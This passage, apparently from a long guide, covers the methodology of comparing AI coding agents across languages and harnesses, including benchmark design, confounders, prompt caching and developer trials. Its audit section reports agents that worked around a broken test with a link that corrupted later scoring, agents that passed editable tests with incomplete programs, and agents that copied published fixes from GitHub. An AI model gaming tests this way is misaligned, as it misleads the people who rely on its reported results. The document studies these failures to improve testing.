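A later version of the paper, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2026), adds newer models. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 86.9 percent in Elixir and 42.3 percent in Python, and GPT-5 scored 84.3 and 44.4 percent. The gap therefore appears in more than one generation of models. But the newer models attempted the same problems as the older ones, so these results can't show whether the gap comes from the language or the problems.

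### Why the reduced set doesn't settle it

On the benchmark's reduced version of 1,586 problems, Claude Opus 4 scored 65.6 percent in Elixir and averaged 64.5 percent over all 20 languages. Elixir dropped from first place to ninth. The drop could mean that Elixir's lead came entirely from easy problems, but it doesn't prove it.

However, the researchers built the reduced set from the results. They took the problems that at least two models had solved and kept the ones with the fewest solvers. If Elixir does make programs easier to get right, more models would solve each Elixir problem, and the reduced set would leave out more Elixir problems. The remaining ones would be those that models found hard despite the language's help, and Elixir's score would fall toward the average. The score would also fall if the Elixir problems were easier in themselves, so the drop is consistent with both explanations.

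To match difficulty fairly, a tester has to match the tasks' requirements. Matching tasks by how often models solve them removes real differences between languages along with the false ones.

The reduced set is also small for comparing single languages. Claude Opus 4 solved 40 of the set's 61 Elixir problems, with a 95 percent interval of about 54 to 77 percent. Another model, o4-mini, solved 73.8 percent of the same problems, its best result in any language.

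### The same problems in every language

A safer design tests every language on the same problems. Programming contests are a convenient source of these problems because they accept programs in many languages. Each program reads its input as text and prints an answer, so the same tests work for every language.

Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LCB*, used the contest problems in LiveCodeBench to compare 12 languages. Some of the problems asked for a Python function instead of a whole program, and the researchers converted those automatically to text input and output. They tested 24 publicly available models on problems released between February and May 2025 and averaged ten runs. These are the pass rates of four of the models in five of the languages:

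| Model | Python | C++ | Go | Rust | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (medium effort) | 71.1% | 72.3% | 69.9% | 70.5% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 74.0% | 75.8% | 56.7% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% | 68.0% | 55.0% | 63.1% | 62.3% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4% | 44.2% | 11.5% | 2.8% | 6.0% |

The first model does about as well in Rust as in Python, the second does 26 points worse in Rust, and the fourth is nearly hopeless at it. All four models got the same problems, so the differences come from the models, probably from how much of each language was in their training data. A developer's report that Rust is a poor fit for AI may be true only of the model they used.

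Ivanova and colleagues conclude that Python consistently comes out ahead. Averaged over all 24 models, Python scored about 48 percent, compared with about 44 percent for Java and C++ and less than 29 percent for Scala. But each of the five strongest models scored one to two points higher in C++ than in Python. Gaps that small may be due to chance, and they are not evidence that Python is the better choice for strong models.

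Even with the same problems, conditions differed between languages. Each program had six seconds per test, which is easier to meet in C++ than in Python because C++ programs usually run much faster. Ivanova and colleagues also point out that a model may work out the right method and still fail because it misreads the input format in a language it handles less well. Elixir isn't among the 12 languages, so the study doesn't test Valim's claim.

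Researchers can also translate existing problems. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, started from McEval, a benchmark with tasks in 40 languages. They note that its scores are hard to compare across languages because the tasks differ from one language to another. They collected its 385 hardest tasks and removed duplicates, tasks without tests and tasks that made sense in only one language. ChatGPT drafted versions of the remaining 227 in nine languages. The researchers checked and corrected the drafts, then ran four models ten times on each task.

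Again, the results depended on the model. Haskell, like Elixir, is a functional language with immutable data. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 84 percent in Haskell and 89 percent in Python, while Alibaba's Qwen 3 scored 27 percent in Haskell and 70 percent in Python. Immutability may help, but it didn't make up for what Qwen 3 hadn't learned about Haskell.

A small trial can use the same design. Thomas, in *aoc 2025 llm benchmark elixir*, gave ten models the first five days of Advent of Code 2025, a yearly series of programming puzzles, to solve in Elixir. Thomas had already used the same puzzles for Haskell, OCaml, Python, ReScript and Ruby. Reusing the puzzles avoids the flaw in the Tencent comparison, but five days contain only ten puzzles, two per day. With one result per puzzle, a model's Elixir and Ruby results would have to differ on at least six puzzles, all in the same direction, to be significantly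 different under McNemar's test. Two models never got past the first day in Elixir, so they provide almost no data.

### Separating the language from the problem

Two languages can have the same pass rate even when an agent needs many more attempts in one of them. To measure this difference, Wu and colleagues counted the tokens that agents produced, including their reasoning, on 100 problems drawn at random from the LiveCodeBench contest problems that work in any language. Five models worked on each problem in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, a functional language that few people use, for a total of 2,000 runs with the same simple harness.

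Token use varies greatly between problems. A hard problem may take 20 times as many tokens as an easy one in any language, which can drown out a difference of 30 percent between languages. Wu and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a mixed-effects model, a statistical method that estimates the effect of the language and the effect of the problem at the same time. They fitted one for each of the five AI models, in the form

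$$\log(\text{tokens}) = \text{language} + \text{problem} + \text{leftover}$$

The problem term gives each problem its own baseline, the language term is how much a language adds to or subtracts from that baseline, and the leftover is whatever these two don't explain. Because the terms are added on a log scale, each language's effect multiplies the token count. If an easy problem takes 1,000 tokens in Python and 1,500 in OCaml, and a hard one takes 20,000 and 30,000, OCaml's multiplier relative to Python is 1.5 for both.

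The word "mixed" refers to the combination of fixed and random effects. The languages are fixed effects because the researchers want to know the value for each of these four. The problems are random effects because they are a sample from a larger pool, and the method mainly has to estimate how widely their baselines vary.

Between 73 and 97 percent of the variation in cost came from the problems, depending on the AI model, so testing every language on the same problems makes the comparison more precise. For GPT-5.5 the figure was 94 percent, which leaves 6 percent for everything else. If each language had its own random problems, the uncertainty would include the other 94 percent, and a tester would need about 17 times as many problems (1 / 0.06) for the same precision. That would be true even if each language's set of problems were equally hard on average, which Tencent's probably were not.

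These are the estimated costs of each language as multiples of Python's:

| Model | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.85 | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.69 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.34 | 1.57 | 1.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.28 |

Models used 1.28 to 1.69 times as many tokens in OCaml as in Python, and for every model the gap was far larger than chance would explain. For GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the estimates for Rust were slightly higher than those for OCaml. Accuracy mostly stayed high across languages. At some point in the run, GPT-5.5 had a program that passed every test on 97 to 100 percent of the problems in each language, and Sonnet 4.6 did on 92 to 96 percent. The exception was Gemma 4, at 62 percent in OCaml and at least 82 percent in the other languages.

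The length of the finished program accounts for little of the extra output in OCaml. Across the three open-weight models, the typical solution had 272 tokens in OCaml and 190 in Python, but the typical run produced 6,706 tokens in OCaml and 2,548 in Python. The finished program made up less than 5 percent of the output in the typical OCaml run. The Rosetta Code comparison measured only program length.

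The multipliers describe a typical problem, but a developer with a monthly budget pays for the total, which may compare differently across languages. Over all 100 problems, GPT-5.5 produced only about 6 percent more tokens in OCaml than in Python, even though its multiplier is 1.30. Sonnet 4.6 produced about 5 percent fewer in OCaml, and Wu and colleagues found that it used more tokens per solved problem in Python than in any of the other three languages. A few very hard problems make up much of these totals, so the totals depend more on luck than the multipliers do.

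### What these results don't cover

The 100 problems are short contest exercises, each solved by a single small program. They don't require an agent to find its way around existing code, use a web framework or choose a library. Agents could see and run all the tests. Wu and colleagues defend this as realistic, because programmers don't hide their tests from agents in everyday work. Access to the tests also lets agents keep trying until every test passes, which helps explain why the stronger models' pass rates differ so little between languages. A trial with hidden tests might find larger differences in accuracy.

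The single harness stopped each run after 40 turns or 10 minutes. Gemma 4 hit one of these limits in 51 of its 100 OCaml runs and 18 of its Python runs. The token count stops when the run does, so Gemma's multiplier of 1.44 is probably too low. A harness with higher limits or clearer explanations of compiler errors could give different multipliers for all the models.

Finally, each model attempted each problem only once in each language, so the leftover term combines chance variation between runs with any real differences in OCaml's extra cost between problems. The study therefore can't show whether OCaml costs about 30 percent more on everything or twice as much on some kinds of problem and nothing extra on others. That distinction matters to people whose work is very different from a programming contest.

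This study didn't include Elixir either, but adding it would be cheap. At July 2026 prices, the 400 runs with GPT-5.5 cost about $100 and the 400 with Sonnet 4.6 about $150, so 100 Elixir runs with each model would cost roughly $60. This would be a fairer test of Elixir than Tencent's, though it would leave much of Valim's case untested. A problem that has to work in 12 languages can't depend on a strength particular to one of them, such as Elixir's ability to run very large numbers of processes at once. For the same reason, Giagnorio and colleagues dropped 33 of 560 older Python exercises as too specific to Python. Identical tasks make a comparison fair, but they limit it to work that is about the same in every language.

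### Why repositories are harder to match

Benchmarks built from real projects come closer to everyday work, but they usually can't give every language the same tasks. The difficulty of a bug fix depends partly on the size, tests and conventions of the existing code, which differ from project to project. Giagnorio and colleagues chose short functions partly because equivalent bug reports in several languages are hard to find. Multi-SWE-bench is an extreme case because its Go and JavaScript tasks come mostly from one project each.

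*LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of long development jobs on large software systems, groups its results by project language. The C# group has only two tasks, so an agent that tries each once can only score 0, 50 or 100 percent. Some agents completed both, and 20 of the 28 completed neither. In six of the seven language groups, the typical agent completed no tasks, so there is little to compare. Results also depend on the harness, as Claude Opus 5 completed 32 percent of the Python tasks in Claude Code and 8 percent in OpenCode.

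A mixed-effects model can't fix this. It worked for Wu and colleagues because every problem appeared in all four languages, so they could compare languages within each problem. If a project exists only in Go, the model can't separate the project's difficulty from the effect of Go. With dozens of projects per language, the differences between projects would largely average out, but SWE-bench's multilingual set has 42 projects for nine languages, an average of fewer than five each.

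The Zstandard and Pandoc experiments avoided the problem by giving agents the same specification and an empty folder in every language. To do the same for changes to existing code, someone would have to write one project in two languages and plant the same bug in both. The two versions would also have to be equally well written, or the trial would partly measure how well the programmers knew each language.

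## Comparing tools while holding everything else fixed

Giving two tools the same 20 tasks keeps either from getting easier tasks, but a developer who switches tools usually changes other things too. These may include the model, the harness and its version, the reasoning effort, the prompt, the project instruction files the agent reads, the agent's budget of time or tokens, its internet access, the machine it runs on and the share of its input that the provider bills at a discount. The developer's post will attribute the result to one of these changes, but any other change made at the same time is a confounder, meaning it could explain the result instead.

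### Models, versions and effort

Claude Code normally runs Anthropic's models and Codex runs OpenAI's, so a developer who tries both as installed is comparing models as well as harnesses. Running the same model in both requires an intermediary. *Skill Roulette* (2026), an experiment on how often agents use optional instruction files, sent requests through OpenRouter, a service that translates between the two companies' formats.

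A failure in this kind of connection can look like poor work by the agent. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's first round, three Codex runs never started because the service hosting the model rejected the format of their requests, so the starting program was unchanged. A tester who looked only at the final programs would have concluded that Codex had found no improvement. Reading the log of at least one run from each tool helps a tester check that the agent started and which model answered.

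Tool versions change quickly. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a count of more than two releases a day for popular harnesses, and a study of 35 consecutive releases of one harness, which nearly doubled its token use on a fixed model without a significant gain in score. A month-long trial may therefore compare an early release of tool A with a late release of tool B. Turning off automatic updates until the trial ends prevents this, and reporting the version numbers lets readers see how old the result is.

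Default effort settings differ too. On October 10, 2026, according to *Skill Roulette*, Claude Code ran Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort by default, and Codex ran GPT-6.1 Sol at low. Setting both tools to "high" is better than leaving the defaults, but the word may not mean the same amount of thinking in both, so a comparison should report each run's cost and time with its score. Omitting the setting can also make a comparison uneven. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka didn't specify an effort level in their requests, and the two GLM models defaulted to their highest.

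### Prompts and instruction files

A developer who has used tool A for a year has learned how to word requests for it, and the same wording may not suit tool B. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), prompts that stated only the goal reduced the model's reasoning in Claude Code but made the work harder to verify in the harness pi. People also help one tool more than another during a session, often without noticing. To avoid this, a tester can write the prompt before opening either tool, paste it unchanged into both, and decide in advance how many corrections each gets.

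The harness adds its own instructions, and *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports their size. Claude Code sends about 4,100 tokens of general instructions and 8,700 tokens describing its 18 tools. Codex sends about 6,100 tokens of general instructions and 5,300 describing its 21 tools. A bare harness with a single command-line tool needs 240 tokens in total. A tester can't make these instructions equal without changing the products, so they count as part of the harness.

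Instruction files in the project are easier to equalize but also to forget. Skills are files of instructions for particular kinds of work. Claude Code loads them from a folder named `.claude/skills`, while Codex, OpenCode and pi can load them from one named `.agents/skills`. If a team has spent months writing skills for Claude Code and then tries Codex for an afternoon, Codex may load none of them. *Skill Roulette* put identical files in the folder that each tool reads. Removing the files for every tool is equally fair, but it compares the tools without instructions that the team will use in practice.

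### Time, machines and the internet

Liu and Han found that, with the open model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode passed 70.1 percent of 445 tasks, Claude Code passed 78.2 percent, and a minimal harness called mini-SWE-agent passed 79.3 percent. OpenCode's lower pass rate coincided with replies that were cut off at the output length limit, which OpenCode does not ask the model to continue. A developer who uses OpenCode with that model and limit will see the same problem, but a higher limit might remove it.

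Time and output limits can also hurt one model more than another. In its Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard run, Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, and sometimes ran out of time or output tokens. The maintainers had not turned on a setting that allows longer outputs, which might have helped.

Testers also have to decide what to do with runs that hit a limit. In *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, a comparison of harnesses by the Belgian research center imec, one or two pi agents kept repeating the same text until the four-hour limit. imec left those runs out of pi's figures because it assumed a fix was coming. The figures are therefore a reasonable estimate of how pi would perform once fixed, but too favorable to pi as tested. Liu and Han score runs that hit a limit like any others, and drop only those interrupted by a fault in the testing setup.

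The machine matters because agents install software and run tests on it. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment from early 2026 in which the company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Each task has recommended amounts of processing power and memory. In the strictest setting, the system guaranteed those amounts and shut down a task's container if it exceeded them, even briefly. The loosest setting had no upper limit.

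The pass rate was 6 points higher with no ceiling than with the strictest one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1 percent of the time. When Anthropic raised the ceiling to three times the recommended amounts, failures of the testing setup fell from 5.8 to 2.1 percent of tasks, but the pass rate hardly changed, because most of the interrupted runs would have failed anyway. When it then removed the ceiling, the pass rate rose by almost another 4 points, while setup failures fell by only 1.6 points. Agents could now use methods that need more resources than a small machine has.

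One task requires fitting a statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing a large set of Python data packages, and under a tight limit they run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and need little memory. The memory limit can therefore determine which of two models scores higher. Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction with its other models but did not rigorously test other companies' models. On SWE-bench, with 227 problems run ten times each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

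Anthropic advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the setups match. A small trial can match them by running both tools in identical containers, with the same memory and processor limits and nothing else running. Anthropic also noticed, without measuring it formally, that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model's servers were busier at some hours. Alternating the tools is therefore safer than running one in the morning and the other in the afternoon.

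Internet access can be a much larger confounder, because the answers to public tasks are online. In Liu and Han's early runs, 71 percent of attempts with the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub. The researchers discarded those runs and blocked every connection except the one to the model. This broke OpenCode's search tools, which download a program the first time an agent uses them, so the researchers had to install the program in advance. imec's agents did have web access, on tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, whose fixes are public, so imec's pass rates may include copied solutions.

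### Prompt caching

At every step, an agent sends the model the whole conversation, including its instructions and the output of earlier commands. In the 312 runs of Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's main experiment, the models read about 74 tokens for every token they wrote. Providers reduce the cost of this repetition with prompt caching. They store the processed beginning of the conversation and charge much less for it when the next request starts with exactly the same text.

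Claude Opus 5, for example, costs $5 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million cached ones. Suppose that during a task harness X sends one million input tokens, none of them cached, and harness Y sends three million, 90 percent of them cached. X's input costs $5.00. Y's costs $1.50 for the 300,000 uncached tokens and $1.35 for the 2.7 million cached ones, or $2.85 in total. Y uses three times as many tokens but costs 43 percent less, so a post that ranks tools by token count would put them in the wrong order for readers comparing costs.

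This happened in a technical report by Lawrence (2026), who ran twelve harness configurations with one model through a single gateway, a service that passes requests on to providers. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka report that counting cached input at its real price reversed several of the cost rankings. Claude Code, the only harness that used the gateway's Anthropic-style request format, got almost none of its input from the cache, while the others got 56 to 85 percent. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's own trial, on a different gateway, the same job cost an average of $0.08 with pi and $1.86 with Claude Code, and most of the gap came from caching. Terminal-Bench's maintainers saw a similar effect on Harbor-Index, a set of 82 difficult tasks, when they ran open models in Claude Code through OpenRouter.

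In all three cases, Claude Code was running another company's model through an intermediary. The results are weak evidence of what it costs with Anthropic's own models, which it can use without translation. A tester who records full-price input, cached input and output tokens separately for every run can spot this kind of problem and recompute the cost when prices change.

### Whole products and single parts

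Which of these things a tester should hold fixed depends on the question. A team choosing between two subscriptions wants to compare whole products, with the models and default settings that come with them. If one product uses more reasoning by default, the team doesn't need to correct for that, because the product's users will get the extra reasoning too. But the team should also compare cost and time. The trial will show which product did better on those tasks on that date, but not why.

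To show that one harness is better than another, a trial has to change only the harness. Suppose product A, which runs model P in harness X, passes 70 percent of tasks, and product B, which runs model Q in harness Y, passes 55 percent. Running P in Y and Q in X helps show whether the gap comes from the model or the harness. If P in Y passes 68 percent and Q in X passes 56, the model accounts for almost all of the gap, provided there are enough runs to trust these numbers.

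Model benchmarks usually run every model in the same plain harness, as DeepSWE does with mini-SWE-agent. Conn points out that developers care about the harness they will use, which may have different tools, prompts and ways of managing long conversations. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, changing the harness but not the model or effort moved GPT-5.5's score by 5.1 points and Opus 4.7's by 2.8. A neutral harness may also be unfair to some models. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one harness's runs scored up to 29 points lower in another.

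### Changing only the harness

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) kept the model fixed and changed the settings of Yuj, a harness Lewis built. In the control condition, the model saw the entire conversation, and the run ended when the conversation filled the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In the other condition, the harness began shortening older command output when the window was half full. When the model kept repeating a failing command, the harness told it to try something else, and it also corrected or blocked a few troublesome commands. With a small window of 20,480 tokens, Qwen3.6 solved 43 of 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks in the control condition and 72 in the other.

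This was a package of three changes, though Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka describe it as a change only in how the harness managed context. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed. The package had a large effect. Thirty-four tasks succeeded only with it and five only without it, a split far too lopsided to be luck, even with one run per task. Three other models also solved more tasks with the package. The evidence is weaker if tasks from the same project are treated as a cluster. When Lewis compared projects instead of tasks and corrected for multiple comparisons, the rise in solved tasks on this benchmark was no longer statistically significant.

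The benefit also depended on the small context window. The count rose from 76 to 87 with 43,008 tokens, but went from 102 to 101 with 262,144 tokens. These results suggest that a better harness mainly helps people whose models run out of context. Quoting the 43 and 72 without the window size gives the impression that any user would gain.

When models have enough room, switching between popular harnesses has usually changed the cost far more than the pass rate. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) reached this conclusion in *HarnessTax*, according to Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka. The study ran seven models on 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Lite and Terminal-Bench 2.0, with three attempts per task in each of Claude Code, Codex and pi. The best pairing of model and harness solved 88 of 90 attempts (97.8 percent) on the SWE-bench Lite sample, so a better harness could show almost no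 advantage there.

imec found the same pattern on 64 harder tasks. Each of its six pairings of a harness and a model solved between 28 and 33 of them. With the model GLM-5.3-Flash, renting the graphics chips for all 64 tasks cost about $23 with Codex and $45 with Claude Code or pi. With Qwen3.8-27B, the three harnesses cost between $9 and $10.26. imec concludes that the choice among popular harnesses hardly affects success, but 64 tasks can't establish that. Without pairing, a trial of that size reliably detects only gaps of about 25 points.

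In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks. For the same model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, while tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Claude Code cost 5 to 30 times as much per success as pi, with similar success rates. Part of the extra cost may have gone to testing, since about half of Claude Code's tool calls ran tests, compared with 22 percent of pi's. A user who can't check the code might still value the extra testing.

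### Rerunning as a control

A gap of 8 points between two harnesses may be no larger than the gap between two runs of one harness. To check, Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, then reran many of the model-harness pairings unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching the harness changed the outcome of 13 percent of tasks in the typical comparison, the same share as rerunning the same harness.

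The harnesses performed similarly on average. Over four models and several hundred easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90 percent interval of about one point either way. Some pairings showed real differences, but which harness did better depended on the model. The most expensive harness cost under 10 percent more than the cheapest on some models, and three or four times as much on another.

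The rerun is also relevant to the popular idea that developers should keep several harnesses because each solves tasks the others can't. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), Codex and OpenCode had almost the same average score with the model DeepSeek Pro, but 25 tasks got full credit only in Codex and 31 only in OpenCode. Choosing the better harness for each task would have raised the share of full-credit tasks by up to 9 percentage points. In *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026), which used 413 tasks, two harnesses also solved almost the same number, and each solved dozens that the other missed.

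Two runs of the same harness would also each solve some tasks that the other missed. Liu and Han found that the tasks only one harness passed in the first run differed from those only that harness passed in the next. A developer who uses a single set of results to pick a harness for each kind of task may therefore be relying on chance differences.

Researchers still disagree about how much the harness matters. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three harnesses, once per task on 642 tasks, and calculated how much each factor contributed to the variation in success. The harness accounted for 0.29 percent, the model for 2.65 percent and the task for 31.7 percent. Most of the rest was unexplained. These shares make the effects look smaller than they are. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is at most 0.25, so 0.29 percent corresponds to a standard deviation of up to 2.7 points between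 harnesses, and 2.65 percent to up to 8.1 points between models.

*How good is your harness?* disagrees with Terminal-Bench 2.0, where picking the best harness gained about as much as picking the best model. Both results can be right, because the size of a harness effect depends on which harnesses are compared. Three well-made harnesses will differ less than a mixture of good and bad ones. Some large effects may also come from how the tester connected the harness to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one harness scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection and 73.4 percent with a complete one.

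### Agents on Rails

Few published comparisons cover a particular web framework, although many developers choose tools for that kind of work. The Rails Foundation's *Agents on Rails* (2026) announced one in August for Ruby on Rails, a framework for building web applications in Ruby. The foundation supports the framework and commissioned the software company Evil Martians to do the testing. The first stage uses small tasks that each test one skill. It compares eight models on accuracy, speed, token use and cost, and checks whether they use current Rails features instead of outdated ones. A later stage will add longer jobs, including building an application from scratch.

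The announcement doesn't give the number of runs per task, which readers need to judge whether a small gap between two models is real. They should be able to count the runs once the raw runs are published, as promised. The announcement also ranks models, not products, so it doesn't show whether Claude Code or Codex is the better purchase for a Rails team.

The foundation started the project partly because programmers kept saying that Rails and AI go well together. Rails has strong conventions about where code belongs, which could leave an agent with fewer decisions to get wrong. But every task in the project uses Rails, so the results can show which models write good Rails code, but not whether models do better in Rails than in Django or Phoenix. Testing that would require building the same applications in each framework, which raises all the difficulties of comparing languages.

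### Trials with a person at the keyboard

Most developers judge a tool by using it on their own work, but what they learn during the trial also affects the result. Suppose a developer builds the booking site with tool A on Monday and again with tool B on Tuesday. On Monday they have to work out which pages it needs and how to prevent double bookings, but by Tuesday they already know. If the site takes three hours the first time and two hours the second with either tool, B will appear to cut the time by a third.

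Starting with B would give the advantage to A instead. A group of developers can cancel this order effect by having half of them start with A and half with B. A developer working alone can build a particular site for the first time only once, so it's better to use the tools on different jobs and toss a coin to choose the tool for each.

The coin also prevents people from giving the easier jobs to the tool they prefer. A developer who hands clear bug reports to an agent and keeps the vague requests for themselves will find that jobs done with the agent go faster, even if the agent saves no time. Choosing each job before tossing the coin is essential, because a developer who already knows which tool they will use can pick a job to suit it.

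In 2025, METR ran a randomized trial of this kind to test whether AI tools made developers faster. It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for about five years on average. They listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor Pro, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

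Before the trial, the developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24 percent, and afterward they thought it had saved them 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 39 percent longer. The slowdown applies to early 2025 tools and to people who knew their code very well, and it is no guide to today's tools. The mistaken estimates are more relevant to informal trials, because these were experts judging their own work and on average they got even the direction of the effect wrong.

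A smaller study suggests how that could happen. METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet work alone on 18 issues from two of the trial's projects. Its code passed the projects' tests 38 percent of the time, but METR's reviewers judged none of the 15 results they examined ready to merge. They roughly estimated, from only four cases, that even the code that passed the tests needed about 26 more minutes of work. A developer may remember the code that appeared within minutes more clearly than the half hour spent repairing it.

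METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 jobs. In February 2026 it reported that the ten developers who had returned from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new recruits took an estimated 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include the possibility of no effect, and METR considered the estimates unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved.

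The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had left some jobs off their lists to avoid doing them without it. Random assignment can't correct for this, because it only covers the jobs on the list. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made the time spent on any one job hard to measure. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but that measuring by how much would require a different design.

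Comparing two AI tools avoids part of this problem, because a developer who loses the coin toss still gets an AI tool. Developers may still keep an important job off the list if they distrust one of the tools, so it helps to record every job that comes in during the trial, including those left out.

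## Checking the tests, the grader and the environment

Counting passes makes sense only if a pass means that the program works. If a test checks the wrong thing, extra runs repeat the mistake. This happened in Yusuke Endoh's 600-run comparison of programming languages. Endoh took more care than most people who run such trials, and another programmer could find the faults because Endoh had published the scripts, logs and programs.

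### Six hundred runs of a small Git

*Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?* (Endoh, March 2026) reports how well Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort, wrote a simplified version of Git in 13 languages. Endoh also tested Python and Ruby with strict type checkers, which report code that uses the wrong kind of data, for a total of 15 set-ups.

Each trial had two stages. In the first, the agent started from an empty folder and wrote the commands that create a repository, add files, save a version and list the saved versions. In the second, it added commands that show changes and return to earlier versions. At both stages it received a written specification and a test script, and was told to make the tests pass. Endoh ran 20 trials of each of the 15 set-ups, for a total of 600 runs across the two stages. The specification used a custom function to label files instead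 of Git's standard one, so that no language could benefit from a ready-made library.

These are the results, with the standard deviation after each average time:

| Set-up | Runs passed | Seconds for both stages | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | 40 of 40 | 73.1 ± 4.2 | $0.36 |
| Python | 40 of 40 | 74.6 ± 4.5 | $0.38 |
| JavaScript | 40 of 40 | 81.1 ± 5.0 | $0.39 |
| Go | 40 of 40 | 101.6 ± 37.0 | $0.50 |
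| Java | 40 of 40 | 115.4 ± 34.4 | $0.50 |
| Rust | 38 of 40 | 113.7 ± 54.8 | $0.54 |
| Perl | 40 of 40 | 130.2 ± 44.2 | $0.55 |
| Python with mypy | 40 of 40 | 125.3 ± 19.0 | $0.57 |
| OCaml | 40 of 40 | 128.1 ± 28.9 | $0.58 |
| Lua | 40 of 40 | 143.6 ± 43.0 | $0.58 |
| Scheme | 40 of 40 | 130.6 ± 39.9 | $0.60 |
| TypeScript | 40 of 40 | 133.0 ± 29.4 | $0.62 |
| C | 40 of 40 | 155.8 ± 40.9 | $0.74 |
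| Haskell | 39 of 40 | 174.0 ± 44.2 | $0.74 |
| Ruby with Steep | 40 of 40 | 186.6 ± 69.7 | $0.84 |

Endoh concluded that Ruby, Python and JavaScript suit Claude Code best, at least for prototypes, and that static languages were 1.4 to 2.6 times slower and more expensive. InfoQ put "Dynamic Languages Faster and Cheaper" in its headline, but the table supports that only for those three languages. Perl, Lua and Scheme are also dynamic, and all three took longer and cost more than Go, Java and Rust, which are static.

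Endoh warned readers about several limits. Endoh helps develop Ruby, which came first in the trial, and had not studied all the generated code in detail. The programs were a few hundred lines long, and static typing may help in larger ones. Anthropic had also given Endoh six months of free access to Claude.

Only three runs failed, two in Rust and one in Haskell. Endoh noted that both are static languages with unusual concepts, though the pattern might be a coincidence. In the log of one Rust failure, the agent claimed the tests were wrong. Endoh took this for a hallucination because every other Rust trial had passed, and InfoQ repeated that explanation. A reader suggested instead that the Rust and Haskell failures might not be bugs, since strict compilers exist to catch errors early.

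### The wrong program

Luu, the programmer behind the Zstandard and Pandoc experiments, later audited Endoh's trial and found that the Rust agent had been right. Each agent left its program one level above the folder where the tests ran, but one test looked two levels up, where there was no program.

The first Go agent got around the missing file by creating a link there to its own program. The link remained after the run ended, so from then on the test always checked that Go program, whichever language it was supposed to be scoring. A later Ruby program could have been wrong on that test and still received a pass.

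The Rust failures happened before the link existed. When Luu rescored the Rust programs at the correct location, all of them passed. Rust had one failure in each stage, which would fit a single early trial that ran before the first Go trial. Endoh concluded that the tests must be sound because the other Rust trials passed, but those trials could pass the broken test only because of the link, so repeating the trial made the correct explanation look less likely.

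Luu reports rescoring only Rust. The Haskell failure remains unexplained, and the other languages' perfect scores still include one test that ran someone else's program.

Two more tests would pass even if the value they were meant to check was wrong. In one, the program goes back to an old version and saves a new one, which should record the old version as its parent. The script looks up the parent but reports a pass whether or not it is correct, so the test fails only if the program can't save.

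Agents could read and edit every test, and there were no hidden tests. Luu found that many programs passed every test despite leaving out large parts of the specification. Either the agents worked toward the tests instead of the specification, or the tests covered so little that an agent trying to follow the specification could pass them with an incomplete program. Claude Code also changed from version 2.1.66 to 2.1.68 during the trial, which probably mattered much less.

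Endoh does not appear to have replied to the audit or corrected the post.

Even without the audit, the failures were never evidence against Rust. Rust failed 2 of its 40 runs and Go failed none. If the language made no difference, the two failures would be equally likely to fall on any of the 80 runs, and the chance that both would fall on the same language is

$$p = \frac{2\binom{40}{2}}{\binom{80}{2}} = \frac{1560}{3160} \approx 0.49$$

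A split this lopsided would therefore happen by chance about half the time. The pattern across all the languages is hardly stronger evidence. Seven of the 15 set-ups use static languages, so if three failures fell at random among the 600 runs, all three would be in static languages about one time in ten.

### What is left of the result

The audit does not bear on the time and cost measurements, and some of the gaps in them are far too large to be due to chance. JavaScript and TypeScript differ by 52 seconds, with a standard error of about 7. But Ruby and Python differ by only 1.5 seconds, with a standard error of 1.4, so the trial gives no reason to rank one above the other.

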